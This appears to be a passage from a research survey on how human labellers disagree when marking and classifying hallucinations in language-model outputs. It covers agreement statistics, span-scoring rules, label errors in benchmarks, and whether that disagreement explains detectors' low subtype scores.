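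So people do find types harder to agree on, but the difference in kappa is modest in *HIVE* and in Bekhouche and colleagues' corpus. (Badave and colleagues' much lower figures for some types compare people with a model.)

### When people disagree about presence

Agreement on whether there is a hallucination at all ranges from almost perfect to fairly poor. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement at the high end for the labels behind a 2026 competition in detecting hallucinations in Arabic. Two people judged answers by 17 models to 827 questions, with a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

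One of their examples shows how much the verified answer helps. Asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, the model answers "In 1945." The year is right, but he graduated from the University of Damascus. Someone who looked up only the year could easily have marked the answer correct, but the labellers counted it as a hallucination because it accepts the false premise.

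Ren and colleagues found much lower agreement on real chats. Three people with computing degrees and training for the task labelled the same 200 conversations, and their Fleiss's kappa for whether a response contained a hallucination was 0.591. If they marked about 31% of the responses as hallucinated, the rate in the finished data set, then two of them agreed about 82% of the time on average, and one of the three dissented on roughly a quarter of the responses. When Ren and colleagues treated one labeller's answers as predictions of another's, the average F1 was 0.738. They do not report how well the labellers agreed on the type of hallucination.

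Verified answers probably explain part of the gap between these two studies. Real chats don't come with them, so a labeller has to find out what is true and, for some requests, decide what counts as a proper answer. But the studies also differ in language, definitions and response length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of verified answers alone.

#### Explicit and implied claims

Even when labellers have a source to check against, their agreement depends on how explicit the claim is. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), two people checked 200 summaries of financial texts, looking separately for three kinds of unsupported claim.

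| Kind of claim | Example | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 0.883 |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 0.657 |
| Implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 0.451 |

When the source contained no absolute amounts, the two labellers agreed on every summary about amounts with a currency. Any such amount had to be invented, so the labellers had nothing to interpret.

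The disagreements about the other two kinds had different causes. Most of the 34 disagreements about amounts without a currency arose because the rules didn't say whether, for example, the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" counted as a second violation. One more sentence in the instructions could have settled these cases. Most of the 50 disagreements about implied quantities concerned summaries that faithfully repeated a phrase such as "remained stable" from the source. The labellers were unsure whether anyone had checked the phrase against the source, so these cases needed more careful checking or a clearer procedure. The fall in kappa therefore reflects incomplete rules as well as vague claims.

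### Additions that readers may welcome

Some disagreements are about whether an unsupported statement matters. For FaithBench, a set of news and encyclopedia-style summaries, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave labellers three categories for suspected hallucinations:

- "Unwanted" content contradicts the passage, or is neither supported by it nor true.
- "Benign" content is clearly absent from the passage, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it.
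- "Questionable" content is not clearly a hallucination, and the verdict may depend on whom you ask.

Agreement between labellers, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.748 for the two clearest labels, consistent and unwanted. Alpha resembles kappa but also works when different numbers of people label each example. It was 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with consistent ones, and fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class.

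Low agreement on "questionable" is partly due to the label's definition. If one labeller is certain that a phrase is wrong and another is certain that it's fine, neither has a reason to call it questionable, even though the label is meant for phrases people disagree about. Comparing labels from several people finds such cases more reliably than asking each person to predict a dispute.

The summaries were also unusually hard, because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors often disagreed about. These figures would probably be higher on ordinary summaries.

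Tolerance for additions can change which model looks best. If only unwanted content counts, GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, at 39%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo followed at 44%. If benign and questionable content count too, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 62%, and GPT-4o had 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made many benign additions, went from 49% to 84%. (All three are models from 2024 or earlier.)

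### Where the error begins and ends

Labellers who find the same error may still mark different words. If a reply wrongly says that the Harrow Street Library "opened in 1921", one person may mark "1921" and another "opened in 1921". A score that requires identical boundaries gives them 0 for agreement. An F1 calculated over characters gives them 0.44, because the marks are 4 and 14 characters long and have 4 characters in common.

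Belikova and Rykov measured how often two people's marks are nested, meaning that they have the same number of marked passages but with wider or narrower boundaries. They used the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in marking hallucinated words, which has 154 texts, each labelled by about 11 people. Among pairs of people who had both marked something but not exactly the same words, 22.3% had nested marks. The other pairs differed in other ways, such as marks that partly overlapped or were on different parts of the text.

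They then treated each person's marks as if they were a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's.

| Score | Against words that most others marked | Against words that anyone else marked |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for identical boundaries | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| F1 over characters | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to a mark that lies entirely inside a reference mark. It suits cases where the narrower mark is as good as the wider one. But it gives a perfect score to a detector that marks a single character inside each error, so they recommend using it alongside other scores.

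The table shows that even a careful person can score poorly under one rule and well under another. A detector that scores poorly at marking errors may therefore have found them but marked different boundaries, and researchers should check this before concluding that it missed them.

### Causes, and what guidelines can fix

Six causes account for most of the disagreements in these studies. A single disagreement can have more than one of them.

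| Cause | Example | What better guidelines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition | One labeller counts any unsupported statement, another only false ones | State one criterion |
| Overlapping types | A wrong year is both a wrong number and a wrong date | Set an order of priority, or allow both labels |
| Several errors in one text | A reply has a wrong date and an invented source | Give each error its own label |
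| Unequal knowledge or evidence | Only one labeller knows the rules of the sport described | Supply the same sources, though not the expertise |
| Different tolerance for additions | One labeller accepts a helpful detail that another rejects | Set a rule, though borderline cases remain |
| Carelessness | A labeller overlooks one digit in a long summary | Very little; a second look works better |

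#### Definitions

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate faithfulness from factual correctness, which people can easily confuse when they compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. For an answer $a$ made up of claims $c$, and a reference $R$, they define the two labels like this, with 1 for a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

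$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

Two careful labellers can disagree because they define hallucination differently. One may count any claim that the reference doesn't support, while the other counts only claims that the reference contradicts. Suppose the reference answer is "1912" and a model replies, "It opened in 1912, the year the Titanic sank." The added detail is true, but the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. The first labeller will mark every reply of this kind as a hallucination, and the second will not.

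Valjakka and colleagues told two people to judge 300 answers by factual correctness and let them consult outside sources. Their kappa was 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88. The study had no comparison group without a stated criterion, so it doesn't show how much the instruction helped, but it does show that people can agree well on whether an answer contains a hallucination when they share a definition and can look things up.

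Guidelines also need rules for cases that a general definition leaves open. Alansari and colleagues told labellers to treat a wrong answer as an ordinary error, not a hallucination, if the model expressed uncertainty. Bekhouche and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if its main point is right but its supporting evidence is wrong. They also accept a date in either the Islamic or the Gregorian calendar if both refer to the same event. Reasonable people could decide the first two cases differently, so labellers need written rules for them.

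Researchers often discover such gaps only when people start labelling. After a pilot, *AraHalluEval* (2025), another Arabic test, clarified definitions that had confused the labellers, added examples of things that are not hallucinations, and revised some categories. Under its rules, a grammatical mistake counts as a hallucination only if it causes a misunderstanding.

#### Types and multiple errors

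A rule for which label takes priority can remove many disagreements about overlapping types. In *HIVE*, an invented name given in place of the right one could be either a fabrication or a factual error. The automatic judge's instructions give priority to contradiction of the accepted answer, so the name counts as a factual error. Two labellers following such a rule would agree more often, but partly because they had learned a convention. Their agreement wouldn't show that "factual error" describes the mistake better than "fabrication".

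Disagreement over answers with multiple errors is easier to handle. Of the 1,789 hallucinated answers in Bekhouche and colleagues' corpus, 22% contain more than one marked error. If each of these answers had exactly two errors of different types, and two labellers had to pick one type at random, they would disagree on half of them. This would lower agreement by 11 percentage points even if both labellers understood every error. Bekhouche and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling the type of each error separately.

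#### Knowledge and evidence

In a pilot, Bao and colleagues found that many sports passages used European sports terms that their labellers didn't know. Other passages contradicted themselves, so no judgement of a summary could be fully right. The team removed these passages, which makes the labels more reliable but also excludes some of the hardest texts for a detector.

It is easier to give labellers evidence than expertise. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which covers four languages, labellers saw an original text beside a version that a model had edited to add an error. They decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination and, if so, which type. Average kappa ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. These labellers could find the changed words by comparing the two versions, whereas labellers of ordinary text have to find the error first.

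#### Carelessness

Even experienced labellers can miss hallucinations, according to Bao and colleagues. About half of FaithBench's 11 labellers had published research on hallucinations, yet agreement was sometimes as low as zero in the first round, when they worked alone. It rose a great deal after they discussed their differences. However, discussion can also raise agreement by persuading someone to give way on a matter of taste, so missed hallucinations may not explain the whole rise.

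The multilingual study also suggests that labellers make independent mistakes. GPT-4 had inserted the errors in those texts, and on average the labellers agreed more with its record of what it had inserted than with one another. This is what unrelated mistakes would produce. For example, if two people each label 90% of words correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with each other on only 82% of words. The result is not evidence that GPT-4 was the better judge, because it had planted the errors itself. The comparison also slightly favours GPT-4, because for texts that all five people had labelled, ul Islam and colleagues kept the labels of whoever agreed with GPT-4 most.

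### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Most test sets give each example a single reference label, so someone has to settle the disagreements. In *HIVE*, the two labellers talked until they agreed. Bekhouche and colleagues sent disputed cases back to the subject expert, and Ren and colleagues let their lead labeller decide.

The main argument for settling disagreements is that many of them come from mistakes. If one labeller overlooked a wrong date, keeping their "no hallucination" label would reward a detector for overlooking it too. Having a single label for each example also makes standard scores such as F1 easy to calculate. And by discussing a disagreement, labellers can find a gap in the guidelines that would otherwise affect hundreds more examples.

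The argument against settling disagreements between labellers is that it hides which labels were in doubt. Suppose five people label two responses, and all five call the first one hallucinated but only three say so about the second. A majority vote gives both responses the same label, so a detector that calls the second one free of hallucination is penalised as much as one that makes the same call about the first. If the researcher keeps the individual votes, the detector could get 40% credit for its call on the second response, because two of the five people agreed with it.

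The way disagreements are settled can also change the base rate. In the worked example, the two labellers disagreed about 12 of the 100 responses. If the person settling the disagreements always sides with the labeller who marked the response as hallucinated, 46% of the set is labelled hallucinated. If they never do, 34% is. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.63 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

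Keeping every label also has drawbacks. It preserves careless labels, and it requires several people to label each example. Ren and colleagues had three people label the first 200 conversations but only one label the other 200, so they could record disagreements for only half of their data.

The two approaches can be combined. Bao and colleagues had labellers discuss their differences but encouraged them to keep their original labels if they were confident. This lets people correct oversights without forcing them to agree on matters of judgement. If researchers publish the labels from before and after such a discussion, others can see which disagreements were slips and which remained, and can score detectors separately on the examples that everyone agreed about.

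## Whether human disagreement explains low subtype scores

GPT-5.2 named the right subtype for only 31% of erroneous peer-review sentences, but people often disagree about subtypes too. That suggests an argument in the detectors' defence:

1. People often disagree about which subtype an error belongs to.
2. A detector can't reliably match labels that people can't reproduce.
3. A low micro-F1 is therefore a fault of the labels, not of the detector.

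In some test sets, human labellers often disagree about the type of hallucination. Two labellers agreed on the type for 83% of answers in *HIVE*, and agreement on FAVA's types was only 60%. This disagreement limits the score a detector can get, but whether it explains the low subtype scores depends on how low that limit is.

### How far disagreement lowers a score

Suppose two labellers each choose the right subtype with probability $a$. When they are wrong, they are equally likely to choose any of the other $K-1$ subtypes, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

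$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}$$

If two labellers agree on 65% of the errors and there are three subtypes, each labeller's accuracy $a$ is about 0.79. A perfect detector scored against one labeller would match only the labels that person got right, so it would score about 0.79. The two labellers agree with each other less often because both make mistakes.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a similar limit without assuming that mistakes are spread evenly. The proof requires only that when one labeller is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. The agreement rate is then at least the product of the two labellers' accuracies. If the two are equally accurate and agree on 65% of errors, each can be right at most 81% of the time ($\sqrt{0.65}$).

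A model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Many researchers nevertheless treat agreement between labellers as the highest score a model can reach. In the simulation, two labellers gave yes-or-no labels with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of those labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the labellers was 0.67, while their F1 against each other was 0.58. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, whereas the labellers sometimes chose the other one.

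In further simulations, the model could do worse than the labellers if it lacked information they used. A prompted detector may lack such information, since it has never seen how a particular group of labellers applies its list.

The limit changes when labellers share mistakes or when their disagreements are settled. The table still assumes three subtypes and 65% agreement. In the last two rows, both labellers give the same wrong subtype to 20% of the errors, perhaps because they learned the same faulty rule, and their other mistakes are unrelated.

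| How the reference labels came about | Score of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| One labeller's choices | 0.79 |
| A third, equally accurate person relabels the disputed errors | 0.91 |
| Someone settles every dispute correctly | 0.98 |
| One labeller's choices, with shared mistakes | 0.58 |
| Someone settles every dispute correctly, with shared mistakes | 0.77 |

Resolving the labellers' disagreements greatly raises the highest score a detector can get, but it can't correct errors that both labellers mislabelled in the same way, because nobody reviews those. If the labellers share some mistakes and detectors are scored against one labeller's choices, a perfect detector scores below the labellers' agreement rate. A detector that copied the shared mistakes would score 0.78.

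These limits are far above the lowest subtype scores. With nine subtypes, a perfect detector would score as low as 0.31 only if labellers whose mistakes were unrelated agreed on the subtype of about 16% of errors. Labellers choosing at random would agree on 11%.

A real detector makes mistakes of its own, so its score combines both sources of error. If it is right with probability $m$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', its expected score is

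$$s = ma + \frac{(1-m)(1-a)}{K-1}$$

If 79% of the labels are right and there are nine subtypes, a detector that scores 0.31 would really be right about 37% of the time, and one that scores 0.56 about 70% of the time. Label errors at this rate could make a mediocre detector look poor, but they are too few to bring a good detector's score down to 0.31.

### Label errors in existing test sets

Several researchers have checked how many reference labels are wrong, but mostly labels for whether a text contains an error at all. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four test sets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Each example has a label for whether a text is consistent with a supplied source. The researchers combined the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM2 and picked out the examples where the combined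 verdict differed from the label. Two of the researchers then judged those examples without seeing either one.

They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in each set were wrong. When the labels were corrected, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and GPT-4o's from 0.74 to 0.83. Always answering "inconsistent" would have matched nearly two-thirds of the original labels.

Part of GPT-4's gain came from how the labels were reviewed. The experts reviewed only the labels that GPT-4 and PaLM2 both disputed, so corrections could only raise the pair's accuracy. Mistakes that the pair shared with the original labellers stayed in the test set. The experts supported the original label in slightly more than half of the disputes, so most of these models' apparent errors were real.

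Label errors can also change which model looks best. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels in a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image. The original "yes" labels were wrong more often than the "no" labels, and correcting them both substantially changed the models' ranking by F1.

### Reviewing labels with the models' reasons in view

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, let people see the models' arguments before deciding which answer was right. They used two sets of news summaries. QAGS-C has 235, of which 51.9% are labelled hallucinated, and SummEval has 1,600, of which 18.4% are.

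GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, read each article and its summary, gave a reason for their verdict, and copied out the first unsupported words they found or wrote "none". At least one model disagreed with the original label on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. They worked separately to begin with, used their own definitions of hallucination, and could see the original label and both models' reasons.

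| Who disputed the original label | Final label sided with them, QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Flagging every summary would have been right for 51.9% of the original labels. On SummEval, the reported accuracies rose from 88.7% to about 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and from 86.9% to about 90.7% for Gemini, where flagging nothing would have scored 81.6%. (The new SummEval figures are partly estimates and can't all be right. Both models supposedly matched the label on 92.4% of summaries, so neither could have an accuracy below that.)

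The models' written reasons may have swayed the reviewers, and the results give this objection some support. The published percentages imply that when at least one model had pointed to unsupported words, the final label was "hallucinated" in 29 of 30 cases on QAGS-C and 65 of 71 on SummEval. When neither model had done so and only the original label indicated a hallucination, the final label was "hallucinated" in 5 of 11 cases on QAGS-C and 8 of 29 on SummEval.

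A quotation could also help reviewers find errors that the original labellers had missed, because a reader can quickly check a quoted phrase against an article. But the reviewers never judged the same cases without the models' reasons, so we can't tell from the study whether those reasons helped the reviewers or merely persuaded them. The procedure also favoured the models when the reviewers could not agree, because the final label then went to a majority of five votes, two of which were the models'. If both models chose the same label in such a case, that label won.

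The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study found many wrong labels without seeing the models' reasons, so persuasion can't be the whole explanation. To measure the effect of persuasion, researchers could show reviewers the models' reasons for a random half of the disputes and include some convincing reasons for verdicts known to be wrong.

The two studies show that label errors can lower a good detector's score on the yes-or-no question by several points, and sometimes by ten. Subtype labels may well contain more errors, but neither study relabelled subtypes, so these results don't show how many.

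### When the type was fixed in advance

Models also do badly on test sets where no labeller chose the subtype. In the peer-review, company-filings and *HAD* tests, a model was told to write an error of a given type, and that type became the label. Disagreement between labellers can't have put random mistakes into these labels.

The labels can still be wrong, because the model may write a different kind of error from the one requested. Before people edited the *HAD* examples, only 66% met the rules for their type. Without those edits, even a perfect detector might have scored only about 0.66.

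*Halluverse-M^3* can be used to check whether human disagreement explains low subtype scores, because two people labeled the type of each model-injected error without seeing the intended type. Errors that both people assigned to the intended type are a fair test of a detector. If a detector also does badly on those errors, poorly fitting labels can't be the reason.

Agreement about subtypes also depends on what the labels describe. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of hallucinations in computer code, a model judge matched human labels for the outcome on 94% of 138 responses. Among the 42 responses that both called hallucinations, they agreed on the tested model's behaviour for only 67%. But when labelling how the hallucination appears in the code, the judge matched people on 29 of 30 responses (97%). This gap suggests that researchers can do a lot to make a list of subtypes easier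 to apply.

### What trained detectors show about the labels

Training raised Qwen3-32B's micro-F1 on the peer-review subtypes from 0.30 to 0.84. No detector can learn to predict random labeling mistakes, so such mistakes can affect at most about 16% of those labels and can't explain most of the errors the model made before training.

Training can, however, teach a detector the systematic patterns in a test set's labels, including the mistakes. Nahum and colleagues found this with DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy was 0.76 on those labels but 0.73 on the corrected ones, and it fell from second to eighth of nine models by area under the ROC curve. The original labels marked too many texts as inconsistent, and the model had learned to do the same. Of the examples whose labels changed, 58% were really consistent, but the model classified only 36% as consistent.

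Testing a detector on different data can help separate skill at classifying errors from habits learned in training. *HalluScope* includes an 8-billion-parameter detector trained to find and classify errors in image descriptions. On the paper's 12 subtypes, training raised the detector's micro-F1 from 0.40 to 0.60. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.53 and GPT-5 scored 0.44. The researchers then tested the detector on HalLoc, a separate set of image captions with three subtypes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and cover only the errors each model found.

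| Model | Errors found | Attribute errors named correctly | Relationship errors named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 89% | 67% | 68% |
| Same model before training | 44% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 76% | 77% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 69% | 74% | 90% |

(All four named at least 98% of the object errors they found correctly.)

Training seems to have improved the detector's ability to name errors on the new data too, suggesting that it learned more than patterns specific to one test set. But it no longer named errors clearly better than large prompted models did. Gemini 3 Pro correctly named a larger share of the errors it found, though it found fewer, and those may have been the easier ones. The trained detector's overall lead on HalLoc came mostly from finding more errors.

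Written rules can give models some of the same habits without training. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on marking and classifying errors in short texts written from data. Without the detailed guidelines in the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20.

### Scoring people and models by the same rule

The most direct test is to score people the same way as the model. Suppose five people independently name the subtype of the same hallucinated texts. The researcher compares the first person's answers with those of the other four, then compares the model's answers with those of the same four. Repeating this for each person and averaging the results gives a human score and a model score for every subtype.

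If people and the model score equally low on a subtype, disagreement between people is enough to account for the model's low score. If people score much higher, the model has a weakness that human disagreement doesn't explain. For this comparison, the people and the model need the same guidelines and evidence, and the human labels must be the ones given before any discussion. All the texts should contain hallucinations, so that failing to detect one isn't counted as choosing the wrong subtype.

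People and the model could score the same but fail for different reasons. People might make careless slips while the model consistently misreads one definition. With enough labels per text, researchers can estimate how often each person slips, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does for emotions. They can then distinguish those slips from disagreements over ambiguous texts.

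Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used a similar design for translation errors. Their main data have three independent sets of human labels for translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They compared the human labellers with each other, then compared four models from 2025 and 2026 with the same people. Two labels matched only if they covered overlapping words and gave the same category.

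| Category | F1 between people | F1 between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, whatever its category | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Inappropriate for context | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

Human disagreement may explain low subtype scores in some categories, but not in all of them. On mistranslations, an F1 of 0.37 is no lower than what people score against each other. On punctuation, people score far higher than any of the models, so their disagreement can't explain the models' scores. These scores also combine finding an error with naming it. Two of the four models ran with reasoning switched off, so newer or differently configured models might do better.

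Kasner and colleagues' study is closer to a hallucination test, with categories such as "contradictory" and "not checkable" for weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. In a comparison on only a small set of examples, the strongest models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly agreed with people at least as well as two people agreed with each other.

The researchers also checked 108 of the human annotations. They judged 49 fully correct, and in another 17 the annotator had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. They judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations correct, though these also covered a propaganda task. Matching these human labellers therefore does not show that a model names errors reliably.

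For natural hallucinations, people and models have so far been compared only on whether an error is present. In Ren and colleagues' real chats, three people averaged an F1 of 0.738 when scored against each other, and the best model scored 0.639 against the final labels. The same people also labeled the type of each hallucination they found in the first 200 conversations. Their original labels could therefore be used to calculate a human score for types, though the rarest type has too few examples for a useful comparison.
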